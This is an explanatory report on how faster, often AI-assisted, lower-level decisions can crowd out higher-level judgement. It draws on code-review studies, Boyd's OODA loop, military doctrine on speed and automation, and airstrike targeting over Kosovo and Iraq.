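# When Decision Speedups from AI Degrade the Quality of Higher-Level Judgement

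## What it means for faster decisions to harm higher-level judgement

Armies, banks, hospitals and companies use software, and increasingly artificial intelligence, to make routine decisions faster than people could unaided. A program can propose targets to an air force, place a trade in microseconds or warn a doctor that two drugs interact. This speed may harm the judgement of the people who decide what those decisions are for. They may have less time to deliberate and fewer chances to notice that the organisation is working on the wrong problem, and their colleagues may object too late or not at all. The worry is older than AI. A passage on strategic planning, reproduced by the decision-making website Farnam Street, describes "a kind of Gresham's Law" in large organisations, in which daily business and crises drive out planning as bad money drives out good.

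A lower-level decision is one that someone makes often, within a given aim and frame. Higher-level judgement means deciding what those decisions are for, which options count, and when to change course or stop. A shop manager who approves a refund for a broken kettle makes a lower-level decision. The manager exercises higher-level judgement by asking why so many kettles come back and concluding that the shop needs a new supplier more than a quicker refund desk. Replacing a question with a better one in this way is called reframing. In an air war, approving a strike on one bridge is a lower-level decision, while deciding what the bombing should achieve, which targets are off limits and when to halt takes higher-level judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, call setting such objectives and limits the "consummate act of judgment".

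A decision's level depends on the question being decided, not on the rank of the person deciding it, so a shop assistant who points out the pile of kettles is working at the higher level and a general who spends the afternoon approving bridges is working at the lower one. The higher level matters because, as Banfield's *Ends and Means in Planning* puts it, less general decisions are choices among the alternatives that more general decisions have left open. An organisation can therefore choose its overall course on a whim and then plan the details with great care, which Banfield calls "functional rationality" combined with "substantive irrationality".

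A decision speedup occurs when an organisation takes less time to get from information to action, or makes more decisions per hour. This report examines the claim that speedups in lower-level decisions can crowd out higher-level judgement by taking the time, attention, rewards or influence it needs.

Higher-level judgement can fail even when every lower-level decision is correct. An air force could identify and hit a thousand bridges without a mistake in a war where bridges no longer mattered. This is different from the simpler claim that fast decisions contain more errors, such as a rushed officer misreading a photograph and approving the wrong building.

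The other is that people trust machines too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, and a person with a whole afternoon to consider one suggestion can still show it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists automation bias and compressed decision cycles as separate threats to a commander's ability to weigh a machine's proposals critically. Time pressure makes automation bias worse, but a chief who distrusts the machine and checks everything is no safer from crowding out, because the checking fills the day sooner.

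### Five routes from speed to harm

Faster decisions harm higher-level judgement most directly by sending more items to the people who must approve them, who are often the same people who set the aims. Each item may deserve its few minutes, but together they fill the day and leave little time to think about the aims.

Organizations can also stop rewarding slow work. Suppose one analyst uses software to file ten recommendations a week, while another spends the week asking whether the team is studying the right market. If promotion depends on output, the second analyst learns to stop asking, even with plenty of time to ask. Xingqi Maggie Ye, who observed a 200-person technology company for eight months with her co-author Aruna Ranganathan, told Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas business school that output once considered extra effort can become the normal expectation.

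A decision-support system gathers information and proposes or ranks options for a person who decides, so it may filter which options reach the leader. If it cuts five hundred possibilities to three within a minute, the leader chooses among those three and sees no sign of a discarded option that might have changed the plan. Human staff filter options too, but a slow staff process gives more people a chance to ask what was left out.

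Another risk is that countable output replaces the aim. Leaders can count approved strikes every evening but cannot count progress towards peace, and faster operations make the count higher and more up to date. Economists have a theory for part of this, which holds that when people have many tasks and their superiors evaluate only some, effort moves to the evaluated ones. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies this theory to scientific reviewing. The damage is worse when the superiors themselves start to treat the count as the goal.

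Finally, an organisation can commit itself to an action before anyone objects. Dissent takes time because someone inside the decision process has to notice a problem, check it, find the nerve to speak and reach the right person. If an order that used to take two days now goes out in ten minutes, the objection comes after the money has been spent or the bombs dropped, and the objector has to argue for reversing the decision instead of making a different one.

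### A chief with 120 proposals

In a simple example of the volume route, a chief works an eight-hour day and reviews 40 proposals at six minutes each. That takes four hours and leaves four for everything else, including considering whether these are the right proposals to be getting. The chief's staff then acquire software that triples their output.

| Proposals a day | Minutes on each | Hours of review | Hours left out of eight |
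|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 80 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 120 | 6 | 12 | none, and four hours over |
| 120 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With 120 proposals, the chief must either spend twelve hours on reviews or cut each one to two minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the general rule that substantive review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the reviewing time available. The chief has four hours for reviews that need twelve, which is enough to review a third of the proposals in full.

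The two-minute option preserves the hours for higher-level judgement but lets more errors through. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in twenty has a serious flaw, that a six-minute review catches 80% of flaws and that a two-minute review catches half. At 40 proposals a day, the chief catches 1.6 flaws on average and misses 0.4. At 120, the chief catches 3 and misses 3. Misses rise more than sevenfold, but review appears to the chief to have improved, because the organisation sees only the flaws it catches and those have nearly doubled.

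A heavier workload can make review less thorough even when reviewers are neither lazy nor biased. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the benefit of checking an AI draft against the delay this causes to everything else in the queue. The reviewer checks only drafts whose apparent risk of error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the value of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from a missed error. A longer queue raises θ, which raises the threshold. In one worked case, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33%, so the reviewer no longer checks a draft with a one-in-four chance of error. This result comes from a mathematical model of a rational reviewer and hasn't been observed in real ones, but it suggests that telling people to be more careful won't do much on its own.

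Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft-owned open-source software projects around the June 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The preview officially supported only some programming languages, so they could compare projects in those languages with the rest. After the release, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own code contributions fell by 19%. This is good evidence that when others work faster, experts have less time for their own work, but it is weaker evidence about judgement, because writing code differs from deciding what a project should become.

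The volume of proposed code changes, or pull requests, has grown enormously since. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that AI agents opened more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites the analytics vendor Faros AI, which found that the median time in review was 441.5% higher in organisations' periods of highest AI use than in their periods of lowest use, and that 31.3% more changes were merged without review. But organisations can adapt, at least in how often they review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that in public GitHub projects, the share of agent-written changes merged without review fell steadily, though it stayed above the share for human-written ones.

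The chief in the example can avoid this problem too, for instance by delegating. If deputies take the 90 most routine proposals, the chief spends three hours on the other 30 and has five hours left, one more than before the software arrived. The deputies need nine hours between them, so this works only if the organisation has that capacity. Leaders can also delegate to a rule. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that where people can specify their judgement in advance, one act of judgement covers many cases. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that AI agents should replace human code reviewers because compulsory human review delays the work and gives only an appearance of assurance. That may well be right for routine changes, but someone still has to decide which changes are routine and notice when the rule no longer fits.

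Better proposals would also avoid the loss, if they were so well made that the chief could see in two minutes what used to take six. Bartolucci and Vivo's test is whether the time people spend on review, plus the expected time spent repairing missed errors, is less than the time the work takes by hand. But a lower average time can still mean longer waits. In their main example, a job takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI: half an hour of review, plus a 15% chance of a long repair later. If a new job arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a typical wait of 33 minutes before someone starts a job done by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because an occasional long repair delays every job behind it. Waits are shorter with AI only once the manual team is busy about three-quarters of the time.

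### The case that speed helps

Speed can improve higher-level judgement. A company that learns within a week that customers dislike a product can question its plan twelve weeks sooner than one that waits for quarterly figures. Slower organisations do not necessarily think more, because many spend the extra weeks waiting for approvals.

Faster routine work can also free time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in 2023 and 2024 with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, from an average of 11.7, and gained almost four hours in uninterrupted blocks of at least thirty minutes, the kind of time the chief in the example stands to lose. Time in meetings did not change. The researchers could not see the content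 of anyone's work, so the hours may have gone into harder thinking or simply into more output. Employees at the company Ye observed filled the time with a wider range of tasks, though that was one firm with no comparison group.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload deplete and rest restores. They imagine a commander who can handle the present threats but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She might let a machine launch interceptors at incoming missiles to save her judgement for decisions that need it. Their argument draws on philosophy and military practice, and they do not measure how fast judgement runs down.

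*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) makes the best-known argument on this side, using economics to argue that AI makes human judgement in war more valuable. Their 2020 essay divides a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. It matches these to the OODA loop, the military strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Prediction means filling in missing information, and judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper and so increases demand for judgement, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter, because the two are used together. They therefore doubt the common claim that replacing soldiers with AI will speed up combat, and expect armed forces to need better-educated people, down to junior ranks.

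The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns the demand for judgement, and the supply is slow to grow. A general's day has a fixed number of hours, and experience takes years to acquire. Training, tools and hiring do increase an organisation's capacity to review, as *Flow-by-Flow* acknowledges, but more slowly than AI can increase the output that needs reviewing. The people who supply the judgement may also never be rewarded for its higher value. For example, an analyst who asks an awkward question can save a company millions and still miss a promotion for filing too few reports. So judgement can be increasingly crowded out even as it becomes more valuable, because a shortage raises its value. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves warn that good data and clear judgement "may not be present" in war to the degree that commercial AI relies on.

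### Three questions for every case

Whether supply keeps up is an empirical matter, and the answer probably differs between a trading floor and a hospital ward. Three questions help in interpreting the evidence from any setting.

The effect of speed is hard to isolate because organisations that speed up often change their staff, tools and aims in the same year, sometimes in the middle of a war. Random assignment, as in the trial by Dillon and colleagues, deals with most of this problem, but the researchers assigned a tool that did more than save time, so the effects they measured may not all come from speed.

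Researchers usually measure what is easy to count, such as approvals, comments and minutes, but these describe lower-level decisions. Better evidence about higher-level judgement would show how many different courses of action leaders considered, whether objections reached them and changed anything, and how long they kept to a plan after it had failed.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits the pattern best. But they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and if the code was improving,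 sensible reviewers would also have approved more of it and written fewer comments.

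## Boyd's OODA loop and the military doctrine of speed

Much of the military theory of why faster decisions win wars comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. Boyd flew briefly in Korea, taught and studied air combat tactics for six years, and worked on the design of the F-15 and F-16 fighters. After retiring in 1975, he spent years on a series of slide briefings, which he revised constantly and never published. He died in 1997, and the briefings appeared as a book, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, in 2018.

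Boyd started from the dogfight. He wanted a fighter that could out-turn its opponent and also gain and lose energy faster, so that a pilot with an enemy behind could slow abruptly and make the enemy overshoot. Tests of two prototype fighters in 1974 convinced him that the pilot who can switch manoeuvres more quickly wins. In his briefing "Patterns of Conflict", he extended the idea to whole armies, with examples running from the Mongols to the German invasion of France in 1940. He argued that if an army changes the situation faster than its enemy can make sense of it, the enemy becomes confused and unable to respond in any directed way, and its organisation eventually collapses. He called this getting inside the enemy's OODA loop of observation, orientation, decision and action.

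### The four steps and the paths between them

Suppose a pilot observes another aircraft bank left. From training and a fight last month, she recognises the start of a turn that will bring it in behind her. This is orientation, the step in which experience, culture and analysis give an observation its meaning. She decides to slow down so that the other aircraft overshoots, and acts by closing the throttle. She then observes what the other aircraft does next, and the loop begins again.

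*The OODA Loop and Lean* recounts that in the 1980s people described the loop as a cycle of observe, orient, decide and act. Boyd sketched it only in June 1995, for a four-slide briefing called "The Essence of Winning and Losing", and his sketch is much less tidy. Air University's *Errata* reproduces the sketch in full after a printing error cut it short. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the effects of one's own actions. It feeds forward to orientation, which has five interacting parts: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and a process of analysis and synthesis, which means taking ideas apart and recombining them. Orientation feeds forward to decision, and decision to action. Boyd labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", so every action also tests the understanding behind it. Decision and action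 both feed back to observation.

Orientation also has two shortcuts, which Boyd labelled "implicit guidance and control". One skips decision and leads straight to action. An experienced pilot who sees the bank begin may close the throttle before she could describe the choice. The other leads back to observation, because people's picture of the world guides where they look. A good orientation therefore saves a lot of time, since most actions need no deliberation. With a bad one, people act just as quickly but look in the wrong places for the evidence that would correct them.

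### What Boyd wrote about speed

Many passages in Boyd's briefings support the view that he advocated speed. Early in "Patterns of Conflict", he writes that to win "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". In a later briefing, "The Strategic Game", he claims that a faster tempo can fold an adversary "back inside himself" until he no longer grasps what is going on. Boyd also cites a German general's principle that "each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage".

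Boyd thought speed helped a side only if it stayed coherent. In "Organic Design for Command and Control" he warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and eventually to chaos. He was responding to a run of American failures, including the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran. The military had answered these failures by asking for more sensors, computers and communications, but Boyd wanted to start with people. He called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act.

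Boyd also came close to describing how fast lower-level decisions can damage the judgement above them. Each level of an army, from platoon to theatre, has its own loop, and the loops get longer towards the top because there is more to consider. He concluded that the faster rhythm below has to fit within the slower rhythm and larger pattern above, or the force loses its cohesion. His model was the German army's idea of a mission as a contract. The superior set the goal and left the subordinate to choose the means, and the subordinate could object before acting if the goal did not fit the situation or the resources were too small. The top level would set aims, match ambitions to means and allocate resources, much as an overloaded chief can free an afternoon by delegating routine proposals to deputies.

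One of Boyd's own cases shows that a fast tempo can be wasted. In 1918 small German assault teams bypassed Allied strong points and succeeded at the company and battalion level, but the offensives failed at the army level. Boyd blames exhaustion, inflexible supply and poor communications, as well as General Ludendorff, who violated his own concept by sending his strategic reserves against hardened resistance. Nothing in Boyd's account suggests that the teams' speed caused this misjudgement, but it may not have been enough to make up for it.

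### How the loop became "decide faster than the enemy"

*Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) traces Boyd's probable influence through three American doctrines: the Army's AirLand Battle of 1982 and 1986, the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* of 1989, and the "network-centric warfare" of the mid-1990s. Supporters of network-centric warfare hoped that shared information and precise weapons would let commanders decide faster than any opponent. Boyd's connection to the Marines was the most direct, since he lectured for five years to every officer who took the Corps' basic course.

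*Warfighting* kept more of Boyd's thinking than the slogan suggests. Marines learned from it that whoever consistently decides and acts faster gains a great and often decisive advantage, but also that subordinates have a duty to give their honest opinion until the commander has decided, even when they disagree. However, the manual came out six years before the 1995 sketch, when the loop was still four words in a cycle, and people who see a cycle tend to ask how fast it turns. Boyd did not always resist this simplification. According to his editor, Grant Hammond, he was pleased after the 1991 Gulf War to hear commanders and news anchors credit the victory to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle".

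The idea then moved into software. Price's *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (2023) explains that the loop underpins joint all-domain command and control, the US plan to connect sensors and weapons across the armed services. In a memorandum on AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told his department that military AI is a race in which speed wins, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Much of the speed he wanted was in buying and fielding software, which differs from speed in command, since an army could adopt AI quickly in order to think more carefully. But Hegseth also ordered work on AI agents that would support decisions from campaign planning down to individual strikes. Campaign planning determines the purpose of the strikes, and in Boyd's scheme it belongs to the slower rhythm.

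### Where delay loses

Missile defence is the best case for speed. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears 15 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 50 seconds. If an interceptor needs 25 seconds to launch and reach it, the crew have 25 seconds to detect the missile, identify it and decide. If they handle threats one at a time, a second missile leaves them about twelve seconds for each. A commander who deliberated over each launch would lose the ship. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, cites the naval defences Aegis and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as systems that predict a threat's path and fire automatically.

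Automatic firing sacrifices little higher-level judgement here, because people had already decided that the ship was worth defending and that its crew should shoot down incoming missiles. Fast defence may even give a government more time to make higher-level decisions. If the defences work, it can take a day to consider its response without the pressure to answer at once that a burning ship would create.

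Speed helps in ordinary command too. If a front changes twice a day and headquarters deliberates for two days, its plan will be out of date before it is issued. Slow armies have not been notably thoughtful either. Their commanders had years between wars to reconsider their methods, yet Boyd blamed more than half a century of terrible casualties, up to the First World War, partly on commanders who insisted on control from the top while their tactics fell behind their weapons.

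Still, people often become faster by understanding the situation better. American pilots over Vietnam struggled with rigid tactics and with missiles such as the Sparrow, which succeeded less than 12% of the time. The Navy set up its Top Gun school in 1969 to give them realistic practice, and Raska credits the training with a dramatic improvement, though other things also changed in those years. *Speed versus Quickness* makes a similar point with an invented contest. One side runs through its loops faster, but the other can follow its opponent's thinking and so controls the pace of events, which makes it the quicker side by Boyd's standard.

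### From one cockpit to a war

A dogfight suits the loop unusually well. The pilot has one opponent and one aim, performs all four steps alone, and sees the result of each move within seconds. In a war, by contrast, governments argue about the aim while the fighting goes on. Allies and neutrals have their own loops, and the person who notices a problem is rarely the one who can change the plan.

The OODA loop is hard to apply even to a single division. The British military analyst Jim Storr pointed out that if a division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, one pass through the loop should take at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. He argued that there is no loop, because armies observe, orient and act continuously and make decisions only occasionally. Boyd's final diagram largely answers this objection, because its feedback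 paths and shortcuts can all operate at once. But if the steps do not happen in turn, an army has no single cycle time for its enemy to beat, and the doctrine of being "faster than the enemy" no longer has a plain meaning.

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Daniels (2021) also doubts that the loop works beyond one-on-one combat. A large force contains many interdependent loops running at different paces, which gives it more places to fail. Daniels adds that talk of outpacing an enemy's loop can encourage leaders to assume that the enemy thinks as they do and has similar information, and can make them neglect timing. A force that rushes through its own loop may lose track of what the enemy is doing, when a pause would have let it strike at the best moment. Daniels does not test these conceptual objections on real headquarters.

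Feedback is the hardest part of the loop to speed up. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare* points out that beliefs and social relationships change at their own rate, however quickly a command system cycles. Suppose a headquarters chooses new targets every day to push an enemy government into negotiating, and a change of mind in that government takes sixty days to show. The headquarters will go through sixty rounds of targets before it has any real evidence of whether the strikes are working. Meanwhile, it can easily start pursuing a high daily count of destroyed targets instead of negotiations. Boyd named "body count" and targets destroyed as the measures of success in attrition warfare, the style of fighting he hoped to replace.

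*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) collects harsher criticisms. Some scholars call the loop unoriginal, too vague to test and of little use in insurgencies or nuclear brinkmanship. Johnson replies that Boyd never meant it as a rigorously tested model, and that it is a helpful analogy for how commanders think under uncertainty. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in the Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, went further and said the loop deserves to count as grand theory. Johnson's defence is reasonable, but it undercuts the doctrine of speed, because a helpful analogy is not evidence that a defence ministry will win wars by halving its decision time.

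### Did operations displace strategy?

In *Alien* (2009), Justin Kelly and Mike Brennan argued that skilled military planning had displaced strategy. Soviet officers in the 1920s used the term "operational art" for the skill of arranging battles into a campaign that served the purpose of the war. The US Army's 1982 manual, which introduced AirLand Battle, made this work a separate level of war between tactics and strategy. According to Kelly and Brennan, the generals at this level then took over the design of campaigns, which had belonged to strategy, and political leaders became sponsors who approved an objective and stood back. The forces became very good at winning battles, but their victories did not always produce a political result.

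This kind of crowding out would work through influence more than time, and it could happen at any speed. A fast tempo may make it easier, since a minister has fewer chances to question a campaign's purpose if the campaign lasts three weeks. But a good reply to Kelly and Brennan is that political leaders can neglect strategy without anyone taking it from them, and that someone has to turn a broad aim into a sequence of battles. If armies abolished the middle level, that work would move up to the politicians, who would have even less time for the aim. A record of won battles and disappointing wars fits both accounts, so it cannot settle which is right.

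### Automating orientation

Johnson is more concerned about what happens when AI takes over parts of the loop. He argues that machine learning works well on routine tasks with plentiful data and stable rules, such as logistics, but badly where data are scarce or the enemy changes the rules. A system advising on nuclear war, for example, would have to learn from simulations. This part of his argument is dated, because he was writing about narrow systems trained on fixed datasets, and AI has since become much more general.

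Johnson's argument about the military leaders who use AI depends less on the technology. Charles Krulak, a Marine Corps general, coined the phrase "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose local choices have strategic consequences. Writing for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Johnson suggests that such leaders, under pressure to act quickly, may reconfigure or ignore their AI tools in ways that contradict their government's aims. Senior commanders may become "tactical generals", who use live pictures of the battlefield to direct small units from afar. They would then think less about the campaign as a whole, and junior officers would get less practice in making hard decisions. Johnson offers this as a forecast and leaves open how the two tendencies would interact.

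Raska divides the loop's development into three periods. Pilots in Korea and Vietnam relied mainly on their own eyes, training and experience. Today software combines data from satellites, drones and radar and suggests patterns, while people still make most of the decisions. In the AI-driven loop that Raska projects, machines would also decide and act within rules that people set beforehand, with limited oversight. He warns of a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability each reinterpret the same event. A commander could then have five accounts of the same convoy and no easy way to recover what the sensors recorded. That would make reframing harder, because challenging an interpretation requires something to check it against.

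### Two arguments about AI from 2026

Sam White of the US Army War College and Brandt Smith, a psychologist at Columbus State University, discuss in more detail how AI might change the loop. Both offer arguments, but neither studied what happened to judgement in a real command when its decisions sped up.

White thinks the loop is turning into a straight line. Software first merges observation and orientation into recognition. The F-35 fighter combines its radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor, and Project Maven, a US military AI programme, turns raw sensor data into targets. Recognition then gives way to anticipation, as systems forecast several possible enemy moves. White's examples include an AI-flown test aircraft that positioned itself ahead of a human opponent's manoeuvres. Finally, anticipation and decision merge into one prediction with a confidence score,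 and the system acts without a human decision once the score passes a preset threshold. White calls this "predict-act". Boyd's pilot wins by going round the loop faster than the enemy, whereas a predict-act system tries to forecast the enemy's move and act first, without necessarily understanding why the enemy would make it.

In this scheme, people exercise their judgement earlier, when someone sets the threshold, and that person may have more time to think than an officer in the middle of a battle. But a high threshold offers less protection than it seems to. If a system acts on 1,000 predictions a day, each with an accurate confidence of 99%, it will act wrongly about ten times a day. In missile defence that might waste ten interceptors, but in a border crisis it could mean ten attacks on people who were not attacking. The confidence score may also be least accurate when it matters most,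 because, as White notes, an enemy can feed false signals to the sensors or do something that appears nowhere in the training data. Among other safeguards, he proposes that commanders adjust the threshold to the situation.

White's evidence is strongest for missile defence and for drones in the last seconds of flight, where the aim is already settled. He names no particular system to support his claim that commanders of whole operations are moving towards approving actions in advance. A reader's comment below the essay makes another good objection, that a combined display improves observation but leaves orientation to the pilot, who still has to work out what the picture means. If that is right, faster systems may be skipping orientation, not absorbing it as White thinks.

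Smith's *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how success can stop a military unit from questioning its understanding of the situation. In his hypothetical example, a unit's first AI-assisted strikes succeed, confidence grows, and people ask fewer questions because fewer seem necessary. Then the enemy changes its behaviour, and strikes on important targets stop producing results. The analysts refine the model, adjust its thresholds and collect more data, but they don't ask whether the pattern they are tracking still means anything. By the time someone does, the situation has moved on. The failure looks sudden, but it has been building since the unit stopped checking its understanding. Smith proposes that success should trigger a review in which the unit states its current model, at least one rival model, and the conditions under which each would fail.

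The mechanism is plausible, and Smith accepts that it also affects slow organisations. He illustrates it with a simple computer simulation in which the environment changes halfway through, and a system that sticks with its old strategy recovers later than one that continually reassesses its strategy. He describes the result as illustrative, and it is hardly evidence for the mechanism, since a system that is slow to change its strategy will naturally be slow to recover.

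Speed increases the number of actions a unit takes before it notices that the enemy has changed. If a unit makes 10 strikes a day and needs 30 days to notice the change, it makes 300 strikes based on an outdated picture. At 100 strikes a day it makes 3,000, unless the faster flow of disappointing results also helps it notice sooner. To keep the number at 300, it would have to notice within three days. Smith's argument therefore depends on whether people speed up their revisions of the picture as much as their actions. Researchers could test this in an exercise by giving similar staffs the same campaign at different tempos, secretly changing the enemy's behaviour halfway through, and recording how long each staff took to notice and how many orders it gave in the meantime.

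## Airstrike targeting over Kosovo and Iraq, 1999 to 2003

The air wars over Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003 put the doctrine of speed into practice before modern AI existed. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdraw his forces from Kosovo, and NATO's top commander wanted far more targets. In 2003, an American-led coalition invaded Iraq to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and its air force wanted to hit some targets within minutes of finding them.

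### From nomination to strike

An analyst or a military unit first nominates a target, such as a radar station, and explains how its loss would serve the campaign's aims. Other analysts build a file with the station's coordinates, photographs and purpose. Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the attack might kill, and lawyers judge whether that harm would be excessive for the military gain. Approved targets are then selected for a ranked list, which staff use to write a daily order assigning aircraft. After the strike, analysts assess the damage so that commanders can decide whether to hit the target again, leave it alone or change the plan.

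This normally took one to three days. The coalition in Iraq had a faster process for urgent targets. It classed enemy leaders, weapons of mass destruction and terrorists as "time-sensitive targets", and the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the war, lists 156 missions against them in thirty days. It lists another 686 against other mobile or urgent targets, for a combined average of one mission about every 51 minutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General John Jumper, the Air Force's chief of staff, had challenged the service to strike such targets in "single-digit minutes".

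To handle the work, the coalition increased the staff at its air operations centre in Saudi Arabia from 672 before the war to 1,966 by the war's second day, but only about 43% had formal training for the job.

On paper, targeting staff also had a duty to question the aims. A 1998 Air Force guide told them to move back and forth between the steps of the targeting process and refine the objectives as they learned more. *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on the history of American targeting, quotes the guide's description of good analysis as "reasoned thought with facts and conclusions, not a checklist".

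### The embassy in Belgrade

During the Kosovo war General Wesley Clark, NATO's top commander, demanded two thousand targets. Even spread over the whole war, that would have been about 26 a day. Jon Lindsay, who served in the war as a naval intelligence officer, wrote about it in his 2020 book *Information Technology and Military Power*. He and Goldfarb later argued that easier prediction makes judgement more valuable. As *Kill Chain* retells Lindsay's account of the war, Clark's demand made it easy to justify almost any target's connection to Milošević's government. An analyst who asked whether hitting one more office would change Milošević's mind slowed progress towards the two thousand.

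The CIA made its only target nomination of the war in these conditions, proposing the headquarters of the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a location from three outdated maps and mistakenly chose the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the right building. The State Department knew the embassy had recently moved there, but nobody had entered the move in the military's database of facilities.

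Several reviewers then approved the target because each relied on the review before, which Lindsay calls circular reporting. Suppose a review catches 80% of wrong addresses. If three reviewers each check the address independently, fewer than one wrong address in a hundred gets past all of them. If the second and third only check that the first has signed, one in five gets through, even though the file carries three signatures. The embassy's slide looked as thoroughly checked as those for hundreds of targets that NATO bombed without such a mistake.

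An intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters that night, before the bombing, with doubts about the target. When asked specifically about collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their buildings from an attack on a military target, he could not put a concern into words. The question assumed that the building was a military target. The strike went ahead and killed three Chinese journalists.

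Lindsay blames uncoordinated handling of information in a tightly constrained operation, and he is probably right that this mattered more than speed. Another week would not have helped reviewers who kept consulting the same database, but a call to the right desk at the State Department might have exposed the error in five minutes. The demand for targets may have made such a call less likely, since reviewers had many similar slides to get through. But the agency that made the fatal nomination made no others, so the error is a poor example of the effects of overwork.

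### Why a thick file is hard to question

Lindsay saw another way that targets escaped scrutiny while serving with an American special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008. The unit hunted suspected insurgents, and its staff summarised each suspect on a PowerPoint slide backed by a folder of evidence. According to *Kill Chain*, Lindsay found that as surveillance added to the folder and the hunt gained momentum, people became reluctant to ask whether the man might be a potential ally or not an insurgent at all. The unit had more ways to add to the case against a suspect than to check the quality of the evidence.

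The thickness of a folder may mostly reflect how much effort people have put in, not how strong the evidence is. Ten reports that all go back to one informant with a grudge are worth about as much as one. The task force was badly placed to notice when reports shared a source, because its staff freely copied and altered files and lost track of where the data had come from (Lindsay, 2017, *Target Practice*).

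The unit carried out more than 200 raids in six months and captured more than 300 people. Violence in the province had already fallen to its lowest level since the war began, and the US Army's manual listed a focus on raiding as an unsuccessful practice for special forces. Lindsay's job was to coordinate work with local tribes, and he often argued, frequently without success, for talks, development projects and intelligence gathering instead of raids. The unit could not or would not measure whether the raids helped.

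Lindsay was one observer with a stake in the argument, and many writers credit a separate campaign of special forces raids with crippling the insurgency. His explanation also has little to do with pace. He thinks the unit preferred raids because its Navy SEAL culture valued them. Struggling with messy data did not make staff more reflective, and he thinks they filled the gaps with assumptions that suited this preference.

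His finding about files suggests that working slowly can also be dangerous. People who spend three months building a case have more time to check it, but also more time to become attached to it. With a file put together in 45 minutes, the main danger is too little checking.

### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting during the 2003 invasion, recommended fifty airstrikes on Iraqi leaders and says that none killed its intended target. Human Rights Watch's report *Off Target* (2003) gives the same result, but it is not fully independent of his account, because he left the Pentagon for that organisation two weeks after the invasion and took some of the report's photographs. However, the Air Force's summary also counts fifty leadership missions, and Dawn's *US air strikes on Iraq failed, says paper* reports that officials described their poor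 record to an American newspaper. Early British reports said that one strike had killed Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as "Chemical Ali", but coalition forces captured him alive that August.

In the four strikes that Human Rights Watch investigated, 42 civilians died. Eighteen of them died on 7 April in al-Mansur, a district of Baghdad where intelligence had placed Saddam Hussein. The bombs landed 45 minutes after the first report that he was there. The bomber's flight took about 12 of those minutes, which left about 33 for interpreting the intelligence, planning the attack and getting approval. A Defense Department official told the investigators that the estimate of civilian harm was inadequate because time was short. Yet Stutz (2003) had reported in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, an article from the military's own news service, that such estimates were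 supposed to precede every strike.

Haste was part of the problem, but so was imprecise intelligence about Saddam's location. It reportedly came from a satellite phone, which gave its position to within 100 metres, while half the bombs of the type used should land within 13 metres of their aim point. The caller could therefore have been anywhere in an area about 59 times the size of the circle in which half the bombs should land. A better estimate of civilian deaths might have stopped the strike, but it would not have located Saddam. Waiting a day to confirm his position would probably not have helped either, since he could have left by then.

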